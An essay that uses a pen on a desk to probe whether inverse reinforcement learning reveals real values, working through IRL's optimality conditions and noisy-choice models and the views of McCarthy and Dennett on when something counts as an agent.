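# Whether a pen has values, and what inverse reinforcement learning should say about objects that are not agents

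## What inverse reinforcement learning does with a pen

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine learning methods for inferring what a system wants from how it behaves. An analyst records some behaviour, assumes that it serves a goal at least to some degree, and computes which goal would best explain it. This goal is a reward function, which gives each situation, or each action in a situation, a number for how much the system wants it. The systems studied are usually people. For instance, a self-driving car company may record human drivers and infer how much weight they give to pedestrians, stop signs and lost time.

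The mathematics of IRL does not require the system being studied to be a person. Suppose an analyst films a pen lying on a desk for an afternoon and runs the film through IRL in the usual way. The result is that the pen likes lying on the desk. Most people would reply that the pen likes nothing, and that it lies there because the desk is flat and nobody has pushed it. But she used the same procedure on the drivers, so anyone who accepts the result about drivers and rejects the one about pens needs to explain the difference. That requires explaining when a reward function that fits a system's behaviour shows what the system values, and when it only redescribes what happened.

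Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the problem its standard form. They had two uses in mind, teaching machines skilled behaviour by example and finding the reward function "being optimized by a natural system". They were presumably thinking of animals, but a pen is also a physical system, and the definition doesn't exclude it.

### States, actions and rewards

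The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a list of states, which describe the situation at one moment, such as the pen being on the desk or on the floor. It also has a list of actions, which are the things the system can do in a state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that these chances don't depend on anything earlier, such as how the pen got to the desk. The last two parts are the reward function and a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

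A policy is a rule for what the system does in each state, such as "always stay put." A policy is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward on average.

IRL infers a reward function from a course of action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for a good policy. On AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who wrote his doctorate under Russell, described IRL as the opposite of planning, which turns a reward function into a course of action. In his example, a person gets up in the morning, washes her face and fetches a coffee, and the analyst infers from this sequence that she values a clean face and coffee.

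Ng and Russell give a reason to infer the reward function even when the analyst already has the behaviour, which is that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). A list of what a driver did on Monday's roads doesn't tell the analyst what she will do on a road she has never seen, but knowing what she was after helps predict it. This promise of transfer makes a reward function worth having, and it remains relevant when the system is a pen.

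### Which rewards make a behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell began with the cleanest case, where the analyst knows the whole policy and assumes that it is optimal. Number the actions so that the policy's own action is action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a, and let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

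(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

holds in every row, that is, for every state.

In the formula, (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is a list of values, one for each state. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the system will collect if it starts there and follows the policy forever. Call this list V. It satisfies V = R + γP₁V, because the value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next, and solving that equation for V gives the expression. The condition then becomes P₁V ≥ PₐV, which means that the policy's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition in a few lines from Bellman's principle, which says that an optimal policy always picks the action with the highest sum of present reward and discounted future value. Since the reward here depends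 only on the state, the present reward is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison.

We can model the pen with two states, desk and floor, and two actions, stay and roll. Staying leaves the pen where it is. Rolling moves it from the desk to the floor, and has no effect if it is already on the floor. The observed policy is to stay. With γ = 0.9, a pen that stays on the desk forever collects ten times the desk's reward, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and a pen on the floor collects ten times the floor's reward. The condition therefore holds exactly when the desk's reward is at least as large as the floor's. Rewards of 1 for the desk and 0 for the floor satisfy it, as do a million and minus a million, or 3 and 3.

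Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy the condition, because every value is then zero and so are both sides of the comparison. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, for any system in any environment. Alexander calls this one of the "silly" solutions. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, gives it as the reason that IRL is ill-posed, meaning that the observations do not fix a single answer. He adds that an analyst can multiply any reward function by a positive number, and add a bonus for entering certain states that is subtracted on leaving them, without changing which policy is optimal. Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy and named it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

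The trouble remains even if we rule out the zero reward and ask for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is strictly best. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a short proof that any policy in any environment is optimal under some reward function. The proof penalises whatever the policy never does and gives zero to the rest. If the policy always does the same thing in the same state, it is the only optimal policy under that reward function. For the pen, the reward is zero for staying and minus one for rolling. The same method gives a reward function to a rock, a cloud or a parked car.

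Reward functions still cannot produce every ranking of policies. In one small environment, the same paper counts 12 strict rankings of the policies, only six of which can come from a reward function. So a reward-based claim about how a system ranks *all* its options could be false. But we observe only one policy from the pen, which gives only the top of the ranking, and some reward function always ranks that policy first.

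Ng and Russell proposed two rules of thumb for choosing among the rewards that pass. The analyst should prefer a reward function that makes the observed action beat the next best one by a wide margin, with a cap on the size of rewards so that the margin cannot grow without limit. She should also prefer small rewards, and she sets a penalty that determines how much smallness counts. These rules are sensible for a driver, but they give an odd result for the pen. Suppose rewards are capped at 1 in either direction and γ is 0.9. Each unit by which the desk's reward exceeds the floor's adds 9 to the margin, and each unit of reward, positive or negative, subtracts the penalty from the total score. If the penalty is below 9, the best solution is 1 for the desk and −1 for the floor, the strongest preference that the scale allows. If the penalty is above 9, the best solution is zero for both, so whether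 the method assigns the pen any preference depends on the penalty the analyst picked.

### Noisy choice

People make mistakes, and Ng and Russell listed this as a problem for later work. A driver who brakes late once does not thereby reveal a taste for braking late. The usual remedy is to assume that the system chooses noisily: better actions are more likely, but worse ones happen. In the Boltzmann model, which borrows its form from a formula in physics for how particles spread over energy levels, the probability of an action a is

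P(a) = e^R(a) / (sum of e^R(b) over all available actions b)

where R(a) is the reward for the action. If actions have consequences further on, the total reward that the system can expect from then on takes the place of R(a). Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) put the same assumption in terms of whole courses of action: those with high reward are exponentially more likely. The slides then put a question to the students: "Is this reasonable?" It has at any rate been popular. An exponential rule of this kind is at the core of maximum causal entropy IRL, the most widely used formulation at the time that Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote their tutorial.

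With such a model, the analyst asks how probable the record is under each reward function, rather than whether the reward function passes or fails. Statisticians call this probability the reward function's likelihood. If she is a Bayesian, she multiplies it by a prior (how plausible she found each reward function before looking), and the result measures how plausible each one is now.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every action multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Hadfield-Menell told Filan about a problem this once caused him. He had inferred a range of possible reward functions and wanted a robot to plan cautiously, for the worst of them. The plan failed, and it took him a long time to find out that the arbitrary constants, rather than anything the robot had observed, determined which reward function counted as the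 worst. He had to choose a reference point on which all the reward functions agreed. Because reward has no natural zero, we can infer at most how much more the pen likes staying on the desk than some alternative, and only if there is an alternative.

### The pen with one action and the pen with two

Suppose first that the pen has one possible action, staying. Then the sum in the formula has a single term, and the probability of staying is e^R / e^R, which is 1 whatever the reward R is. A hundred frames of a motionless pen therefore have probability 1 under every reward function, and seeing them doesn't change a Bayesian analyst's beliefs about the reward. Ng and Russell's condition doesn't rule out any reward function either, because it compares the policy's action with every other action, and here there are no others.

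This result is correct, because behaviour carries no information about reward when reward makes no difference to behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues applied this principle to robots. In one of their examples, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach pots of gold, and the robot later meets lava. The designer's tests had no lava in them, so any reward she gave to lava would have produced the same behaviour, and the robot should therefore treat that reward as uninformative. Similarly, a pen with only one action would behave the same way under any reward function, so we can't infer its reward from its behaviour.

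Now suppose instead that at each moment the pen could stay or roll. To keep the sums short, treat each frame as a separate choice with no later consequences, and let d be the reward for staying minus the reward for rolling. The Boltzmann formula becomes

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

and the probability of a hundred stays in a row is this number multiplied by itself a hundred times.

| d (reward for staying minus reward for rolling) | P(stay) in one frame | Probability of 100 stays |
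|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1 | 0.73 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 0.88 | about 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.993 | about 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | about 0.995 |

A pen with no preference between staying and rolling would produce this film about once in 10³⁰ tries, while a pen with d = 5 would produce it about half the time. By the usual standards of statistics, this is overwhelming evidence, so the analyst reports that the pen strongly prefers to stay.

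The film alone cannot determine the strength, d, because a larger d always fits slightly better, so without a prior the best estimate is infinite. If the analyst starts with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most plausible d is about 3.4. With a standard deviation of 5, it is about 6.0. If she keeps the narrower prior but divides the same afternoon into a thousand frames, the estimate is about 5.2, even though the pen's behaviour has not changed.

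The weak and strong results come from the same pen and the same film. They differ only because of the list of actions, which the analyst wrote before she looked at the film. IRL takes this list as an input and has no step for checking it.

The analyst who allows the pen only one action can add that draughts and elbows sometimes move pens, so that the pen stays in place with some probability p in each frame. An MDP can include this in its transition probabilities. If p is 0.993, the probability of a hundred stays is about 0.51, the same figure that the other analyst got from d = 5. The figures match because d is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the odds of staying. One analyst attributes the pen's steadiness to physics and the other attributes it to the pen's preferences, but their predictions for this film are identical. We can call this kind of attribution trivial, meaning that it fits the behaviour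 but adds no information to the plain description.

Pens roll, but a motion that can happen to an object is not necessarily an action the object can take. The formalism represents the first with transition probabilities and the second with actions, but it has no rule for telling them apart. An analyst who lists "brake" among a driver's options relies on knowledge that is not in the film. The car has a brake pedal, the driver pressed it yesterday, and she can answer if we ask why she did not press it today. No such knowledge exists for the pen, so an analyst who lists "roll" among its actions is making it up.

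The noisy model also changes the meaning of indifference. The zero reward always fits under Ng and Russell's condition, but it fits the pen very badly under noisy choice, because a system with no preference between two actions would take each half the time. People who deny that the pen has values don't expect it to roll half the time. They deny that it chooses at all, and no value of d expresses that. Filan remarked in the same conversation that an analyst can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but hardly from one that leaves out the true hypothesis. The two-action analyst has left out the hypothesis that the pen does not choose, and more film will not correct that omission.

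Most versions of the model also include a setting for how reliably the system picks what it wants, and this setting multiplies d. A weak preference that the pen pursues very reliably would therefore produce the same film as a strong preference that it pursues carelessly. The same problem arises for any system, because without some further assumption, no amount of behaviour can separate what the system wants from how well it pursues it.

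### The assumption of an agent

The pen fits IRL's assumption of optimal behaviour better than any human being does. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal, and the pen's always has been under a reward function that penalises rolling. Hadfield-Menell pointed out on AXRP that IRL also assumes the person doesn't know they are being watched, since people who know tend to behave differently. The pen meets that assumption too. If it is still a bad subject for IRL, the problem must be something else that the method assumes about it.

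In an earlier interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Lucas Perry suggested that IRL might be an empirical way to find out what any given agent's values are. Hadfield-Menell allowed that this was one way to see it and offered another. Every method of learning from data needs a bias, in the technical sense of a leaning that determines how it generalizes from the cases it has seen to new ones. He said IRL is a bias in modelling behaviour, in which the analyst models what she observes as something accomplishing a goal, and described it as "building in this agent-based assumption into behavior modeling".

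This description seems right to me, and it makes the pen much less puzzling. The analyst assumed that the pen was an agent when she set up the problem, and IRL then computed the goal that best fits an agent that behaves like that. As Hadfield-Menell says, the assumption provides a certain way of generalising to new environments, but this is also where it can go wrong. An analyst who believes that the pen has a strong wish to stay, and who has no other information, will wrongly expect it to stay when someone tilts the desk.

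In a second conversation with Perry, the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell said of human preferences that "there is a sense in which that is ultimately a fiction of some kind", though a useful one for talking about ourselves and for cooperating. If he is right, the driver differs from the pen in how useful the fiction is, and perhaps in nothing deeper, so applying IRL only to people may not solve the problem. He made the remark in passing and did not claim to know the answer to the philosophical question, so it should not be given too much weight.

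He also asked where to draw the boundary of the agent, a question that the film of the pen hides. His own work on cooperative IRL, in which a robot learns a person's goal by interacting with her, draws it around the person and the robot together instead of the robot alone. The same change can be made for a pen. When a pen is writing a letter, its path across the paper looks purposeful, and an analyst who treats the pen alone as the agent will credit it with an interest in spelling. An analyst who includes the hand will attribute that interest to the pen and hand together, as most of us would.

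We can also draw the box much wider. When Perry asked about evolution in the 2018 interview, Hadfield-Menell described a perspective on which people are "a tool along that way" rather than what evolution is optimising for. He called it an interesting perspective and went no further. But if we can treat a person as the tool of a process that has no mind, the order in which values pass from users to tools is less obvious than the letter-writer makes it seem.

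People's intuitions about goals also depend on more than behaviour. Hadfield-Menell likes to ask whether a chess program whose advice is wrong 90 per cent of the time shares the player's goal. Perry said no, as most people do. Yet people almost always call the program aligned with the player but stupid if they first hear that it searches for a win, has a correct test for what counts as one, and runs out of computing power unless the win is within ten steps. The advice is equally bad in both cases, so people plainly take the inner workings into account, whether or not they are right to.

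Inverse reinforcement learning assumes an agent but has no test for whether something is one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* (SensorimotorAI, 2026), a summary of a talk by Mani Hamidi of the University of Tübingen, lists the lack of a formal theory of agency as one of three dogmas of reinforcement learning as a whole. Hamidi uses evolutionary ideas to address the other two, but he thinks they are not enough for this one and would look to thermodynamics and the physics of how things keep themselves in existence. There is not yet a theory of this kind that an analyst could use to decide how to treat the pen.

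Philosophers were arguing about similar objects, especially thermostats, long before anyone wrote an IRL algorithm. Daniel Dennett called it the "intentional stance" when we predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. IRL turns this practice into a computation. There are four competing views on what must be true of a thing before we can learn anything about its values this way.

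- Every system has values of some kind, so the pen has them too, however thin they may be.
- A system has values where crediting it with them improves our predictions, and for the pen on the desk it does not.
- Values need something inside the system that plans, or that changes what the system does when the consequences change, and the pen has nothing of the sort.
- The pen does have a purpose, which is to write, but it is a derived purpose that belongs to the people who make pens and use them.

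## The view that every system has values of some kind

The most permissive of the four views is that the pen has the values IRL assigns to it, and that a driver just has much more of the same thing. Hardly anyone defends this view in full, but several writers have defended parts of it, and those parts make a better case for it than the pen example alone would suggest.

Almost everyone accepts the sentence "The dog wants to go out," which John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, discussed in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983). The sentence is useful because it connects the dog's behaviour, its likely next moves and the state of its nerves, and because we learn something from it that we also learn from similar sentences about people. Someone who says it is doing more than reporting what the dog did, since dogs have many ways of showing that they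 want to go out. But she isn't claiming that the dog can form the thought "I want to go out", or even that it knows it is a dog. An animal can want things in this sense without having much of a mind, and nobody has found an obvious point at which a thing becomes too simple for the word to apply.

McCarthy considered mental qualities one at a time, so that a machine could have a belief or two without having feelings or a sense of humour. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), his notes on a lecture in which Dennett set out the intentional stance, he complained that Dennett's criteria were too strict. He compared them to starting the number system with 2 to convince sceptics that numbers make sense. He put the thermostat at level 1, or perhaps 2. Nobody would have invented numbers just to talk about zero and one, or beliefs just to talk about thermostats. But once we have the concept,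 it covers the simple cases too, and they are the easiest to examine because so little is going on in them.

The argument from degrees is incomplete, because a concept can have a blurred edge and still exclude many things. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, yet a man with a full head of hair isn't slightly bald. The permissive view therefore holds only if wanting is like temperature, which every object has, rather than like baldness. McCarthy's comparison with numbers doesn't settle this, because zero is also a number, and people who deny that the pen wants anything can agree that its level of wanting is zero.

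### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand how the machine is built, what it has done or will do, or how to repair or improve it. He doubted that such ascriptions were ever logically necessary, even for people. They are most straightforward for machines we understand completely, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose workings we mostly don't know.

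Someone with a complete listing of a program could in principle predict everything it does by simulating it, without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy replied that the simulation might run a billion times too slowly, that we usually can't see what state the program is in, and that no finite number of simulations would prove a general statement about its behaviour. A repairer can also find a fault by asking what the machine wrongly believes before looking for the part responsible. All these reasons come from the limits of our knowledge.

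McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* describes a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy credits it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he is partly trying to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy.

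He set limits on which beliefs we may ascribe. He wrote B(s, p) for the statement that a machine in state s believes the sentence p, and then listed criteria for judging a whole scheme B. The beliefs should change sensibly as information comes in, they should be as consistent as possible, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two schemes account for the same behaviour and internal changes, but one ascribes only some of the beliefs that the other does, he thought we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs. He noted that this rule assigns no beliefs to stones "that don't change and don't behave".

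Ascribing no values to a pen lying on a desk accounts for its behaviour just as well as ascribing a fondness for the desk, so by McCarthy's rule we should ascribe none. The fondness also fails his test of legitimacy, which requires an ascription to give the same information about an object as it would about a person. If we hear that a guest wants to stay at the table, we expect her to object when someone moves her chair, or to come back afterwards. The same words about the pen give us no such expectation, or a false one. McCarthy remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats and yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them, so the pen's simplicity is not the problem. His argument is probably the best one for a permissive attitude towards machines, but it does not support ascribing values to a pen.

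McCarthy found mental language useful for diagnosing a problem with the heating in his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The actual cause was that a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck. To ask the right questions, he had to separate what the system believed, what it was trying to do and what it was able to do, which nobody has a reason to do for a pen on a desk.

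### Concepts that work only inside a theory

In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, McCarthy also argued that beliefs and similar concepts have meaning only inside approximate theories, which leave out most of the detail and work only under certain conditions. Outside those conditions, ordinary usage does not settle whether a concept applies, and we have to improvise. This was his reply to critics who ask exactly when a thing has a want, and who assume that a concept has meaning only if we can say whether it applies in every possible state of the world.

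For example, he calls a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To judge this, we must change the intentions and hold everything else fixed. Suppose a quantity u depends on x, y and z, and that u is 3 when all three are 1, and 5 when x is 2 and the others are still 1. Within this theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true, though outside it someone could object that if x were 2, y would be 3. Similarly, two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell can settle the matter from a film, because they share a theory of skiing in which bending the knees and shifting the weight can be changed separately.

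To evaluate the sentence "the pen would have rolled if it had wanted to," we would have to change what the pen wants and hold the rest fixed. We can't do this in the physics of pens, which has no component for what the pen wants. An IRL model does have such a component, the reward function, and the sentence comes out true inside the model, but only because the analyst assumed an agent from the start. McCarthy's point answers critics who demand too much precision about the thermostat. It does not support the claim that *every* system has values, because that claim goes well beyond the conditions under which the theory works.

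### The ball and the soap bubble

The pen is a hard case for the permissive view partly because it does nothing. A ball on a smooth hillside, by contrast, rolls to the bottom wherever we release it. A soap bubble pushed out of shape springs back into a sphere, the shape with the smallest surface area for the air inside. Things that reach the same end from many starting points look purposeful, and saying that the ball "prefers" the bottom gives us some information about where it will go from places we haven't tried.

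The bubble example comes from an essay, *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, which proposes that people acquire many of their values by reading goals into their own past behaviour and then adopting those goals. The essay distinguishes explanations that make different, testable predictions from descriptions that can both be true and useful at once. Wanting a small surface and obeying the local laws of gas pressure and surface tension are two such descriptions of the bubble, though the essay adds that the wanting "needs more qualification than the law-following". The ball suggests one qualification, because even if it wants to be lower, it will stop in any dip on the way down rather than climb a few centimetres to reach a lower valley. If the essay is right about people, they differ from the bubble because reading a goal into their past behaviour changes how they behave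 afterwards.

We also can't easily say which object has the ball's preference. The ball's roundness only makes it roll easily, while gravity determines the direction and the hill determines where it stops. A preference for that place can only belong to the ball, gravity and the hill together. Even in this larger system, the preference is hardly separate from the capability, because roundness and gravity explain both why and how the ball goes down. We can't change part of the ball so that it aims for the hilltop and is just as good at getting there.

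A thermostat has a separate part, the dial, that sets its goal. Turning the dial from 20 degrees to 15 changes the temperature the thermostat works towards but leaves the thermometer, the wiring and the furnace as they were. Cutting the wires leaves the goal unchanged but stops the thermostat from acting on it. McCarthy wanted to keep saying that a thermostat with cut wires knows whether the room is too cold, because this helps whoever has to fix it. IRL relies on the same separation when it splits behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it describes how well or badly a system pursues what it wants. In the thermostat, the dial corresponds to the reward function and the wires to the planner. We can write down a similar split for the ball or the pen, but nothing in either object corresponds to it.

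### Systems that solve a decision problem

So far the permissive view has relied on examples. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer an exact condition. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state directly. It has hidden states h, actions a, sensor values s and a reward r(h, a). It also has a rule κ(h′, s | h, a), which gives the probability that the hidden state becomes h′ and the sensor shows s after action a in state h. Since the agent doesn't know h, it works with a belief b, which gives each hidden state a probability. After the agent acts and sees s, its belief changes by Bayes's rule:

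b′(h′) = [Σₕ κ(h′, s | h, a) b(h)] / [Σₕ Σₖ κ(k, s | h, a) b(h)]

Like h′, k runs over the possible next hidden states. The numerator is the probability of arriving in h′ and seeing s, and the denominator is the probability of seeing s. A solution is a rule π* that picks, for each belief, an action with the highest expected discounted reward.

The thing that we want to interpret is just a machine. It has internal states m, it receives inputs i that move it from state to state, perhaps with some randomness, and its state fixes its output ω(m). An interpretation adds a POMDP and a map ψ that assigns a belief to each internal state. Biehl and Virgo require it to be consistent in two respects:

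- Whenever an input takes the machine from m to m′, the belief ψ(m′) must be the one that Bayes's rule produces from ψ(m), given that input and the output ω(m). Inputs that the POMDP treats as impossible are exempt.
- The output must always be the best action for the assigned belief, so ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

They call the machine together with such a POMDP an agent. The idea comes from Dennett, who would ask whether the interpretation improves our predictions, but they ask only whether it is consistent with the machine's dynamics.

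Their example uses a decision problem that Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, and its output is 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If m is 0 and the input is 1, a formula gives the next state as 15/20 − 1/2, which is 0.25. The formula doesn't mention beliefs, but suppose we read m as the probability the machine assigns to a hidden state being 1 rather than 2. Then m = 0 means certainty that the hidden state is 2. The machine's output is 1, and this action leads from hidden state 2 to either hidden state with probability 1/2. The input 1 then has probability 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. By Bayes's rule, the new probability of hidden state 1 is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), which is also 0.25.

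The condition is easy to meet because the beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, the hidden states need not exist, and the machine never receives the rewards. We can model the pen as a machine with one internal state and the constant output "stay", and give it a POMDP with a single hidden state and a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for rolling. The pen's belief always assigns probability 1 to the only hidden state, no input can change that belief, and staying is always the best action. Both conditions hold, so the pen with this POMDP is an agent.

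Much the same trick works for any machine without randomness. Let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's own internal state, and give a reward of 1 for whatever the machine does in that state. The trick can fail when there is randomness. Suppose that draughts sometimes roll the pen, and that the model has only one possible input, so the draughts count as chance. The pen's next state is then sometimes "staying" and sometimes "rolling" after the same input. The Bayesian condition requires both states to carry the same belief, and the other condition requires the same belief to lead to the same output. The outputs differ, so this definition counts the perfectly still pen as an agent but not the draughty one, a distinction few people would have drawn.

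### Goals for any input-output system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) set aside internal states and consider only a system's outward behaviour. They describe the system as a transducer, which specifies the probabilities of its next output and, for each possible input and output at that step, another transducer that describes its behaviour from then on. A transducer therefore covers what the system would do under every sequence of inputs, which is far more than a film of one afternoon could record.

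The other half of their framework is the teleo-environment, a second transducer that takes the system's actions and returns sensor values, along with a signal, hidden from the system, that indicates whether it has succeeded. A system is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other behaviour has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. We may then attribute the teleo-environment to the system as its combined beliefs and goal. The interpreter chooses the environment as well as the goal, so she has even more freedom than an analyst usually has in IRL.

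McGregor and colleagues find that, under definitions this loose, every system has at least one interpretation, though it may be trivial. A teleo-environment where success never occurs fits any system, just as the zero reward fits any behavior in IRL.

They then ask when a teleo-environment specifies a system, meaning that the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that a system can be specified in this way if and only if it is deterministic. Random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, so are the behaviours it mixes, so it isn't the only optimal one. A deterministic system can be specified by a teleo-environment in which any departure from the system's behaviour removes all further chance of success. This is the same trick as the reward function that penalises whatever a policy never does.

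Suppose the pen gets a coin toss for success in each frame, as long as it has stayed put in every frame so far. A pen that rolls at once has no chance, and one that stays for nine frames and rolls in the tenth succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)⁹, or about 0.998. Only a pen that always stays is certain to succeed eventually, so this goal completely specifies the pen's behaviour. No goal could completely specify the behaviour of a person whose choices contain any real randomness.

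The attribution also has to hold over time. If a system is optimal for a teleo-environment now, then after one more step it is optimal for an updated version, which conditions on what the system did and sensed and on success not having occurred, even if it did occur. McGregor and colleagues call this rule value-laden filtering. Suppose that a first step succeeds nine times out of ten, that action A would bring a second success after that, and that only action B would bring a first success after a failure. An agent that can't tell whether the first step succeeded should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing to it. The rule changes nothing for the pen, which faces the same coin tosses after a frame without success.

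These results change somewhat if we compare a system only with others that share its limits. A driver who must leave at the second junction but can't remember whether she has passed the first does best to decide at random whether to leave at each junction. The companion paper uses a version of this puzzle to show that random behaviour can be the unique optimum among systems without memory, and that value-laden filtering can then fail.

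### Whether an attribution true of everything says anything

An obvious objection is that if everything has values, we learn nothing from being told that a pen has them. Dennett himself raised a version of this objection, using a lectern as his example. Defenders of the permissive view can't easily dismiss it, because McCarthy's argument includes the same requirement. He held that an ascription carries information only if it distinguishes a machine's present state from its other possible states, or the machine from other machines. Ascribing "values of some kind" to the pen doesn't distinguish it from anything.

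McGregor and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, describing their result about deterministic systems as in a sense a "no-go theorem", since one might have hoped to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They study what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent. They don't claim that the pen or the thermostat truly is one, and they leave open whether real agency requires something more.

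The best reply for the permissive view is that some attributions can still be more informative than others. The theory can measure part of this difference by how much behaviour an attribution rules out. The teleo-environment where success never occurs rules out no behaviour, so we can recognise it as trivial. The coin-toss goal rules out everything except staying, so by this measure it is as informative as an attribution can be. Yet it is still trivial, because we wrote it by copying down what the pen does and calling every departure a failure. The authors expect such attributions to be fruitful rarely, if ever, and they concede that their framework cannot yet determine which attributions are better.

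McCarthy's criteria may supply the missing standard. He preferred schemes that ascribe less and that cover a family of machines rather than a single one. "Keep the room near 20 degrees" covers both a thermostat that signals a furnace and one that opens a radiator valve, whereas a goal copied from the behaviour of either would have to be rewritten for the other. The pen's coin-toss goal has no such advantage, and it is longer than the plain description it replaces (comparing the lengths of descriptions is one way to make this exact). So the reply works for the thermostat, but only with a standard from outside the formal theory, and by that standard the pen's values are still trivial.

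McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory and computing power. Bounded rationality might well help explain why some attributions suit a real animal or machine better than others. But the pen's behaviour is optimal for the coin-toss goal among all possible systems, so it is also optimal among any smaller group that includes the pen. Comparing the pen with fewer systems can therefore add new attributions, but it can't rule out attributing the coin-toss goal to the pen.

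## The view that values belong where they improve prediction

Dennett would reject the pen's coin-toss goal because nobody can use it to learn anything new about the pen. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) held that if we can reliably predict much of a system's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires, it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that there is nothing more to being a believer. On this view, whether a pen has values depends on how well crediting it with them predicts its behaviour, compared with other ways of predicting it.

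### One click in three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. We can try all three on a retractable pen with its point in, just before someone presses the button.

When we take the physical stance, we predict what the pen will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. In a common type of pen, the thumb pushes the refill down against a spring, and sloping plastic teeth turn a small collar on the way down. When the thumb lifts, the spring pushes the collar up against a ledge, which holds the point out. We would need the force of the thumb, the stiffness of the spring and the friction between the parts to calculate this properly. That is a lot of work to predict one click, but we can use the same method to predict what happens if the spring has snapped or the barrel is full of glue.

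From the design stance, we ignore the springs and collars and predict that a press will bring the point out, because manufacturers make these pens to do that. Dennett's example was an alarm clock, which almost anyone can predict without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Such predictions assume that the thing works as its makers intended. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics to predict what it will do.

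From the intentional stance, we treat the pen as a rational agent. Suppose it wants to write and believes that people press the button when they are about to write. We would then predict that pressing the button makes the point come out. This is correct, but we could already predict it from the design stance, and the intentional stance is easier to get wrong. If the pen's owner leans on the button while the pen is in his shirt pocket, an agent that wanted to write would keep its point in to save ink, but the pen's point comes out and stains the shirt. We could add that this pen takes every press as a request to write, but we know to add that only because we know how the pen works.

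The intentional stance is the convenient one for predicting a chess computer. Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent does better to work out the best move for winning from the current position and expect the computer to play it. Like the design stance, this method assumes that the machine is working, but it also assumes that the design is good, so it can fail in more ways. We can treat the same computer as an agent when we play against it, as a design when we improve the program, and as a physical object when we repair it.

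### Working out what a thing wants

The procedure for the intentional stance that Dennett gave in 1981 has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants, in the light of what it believes.

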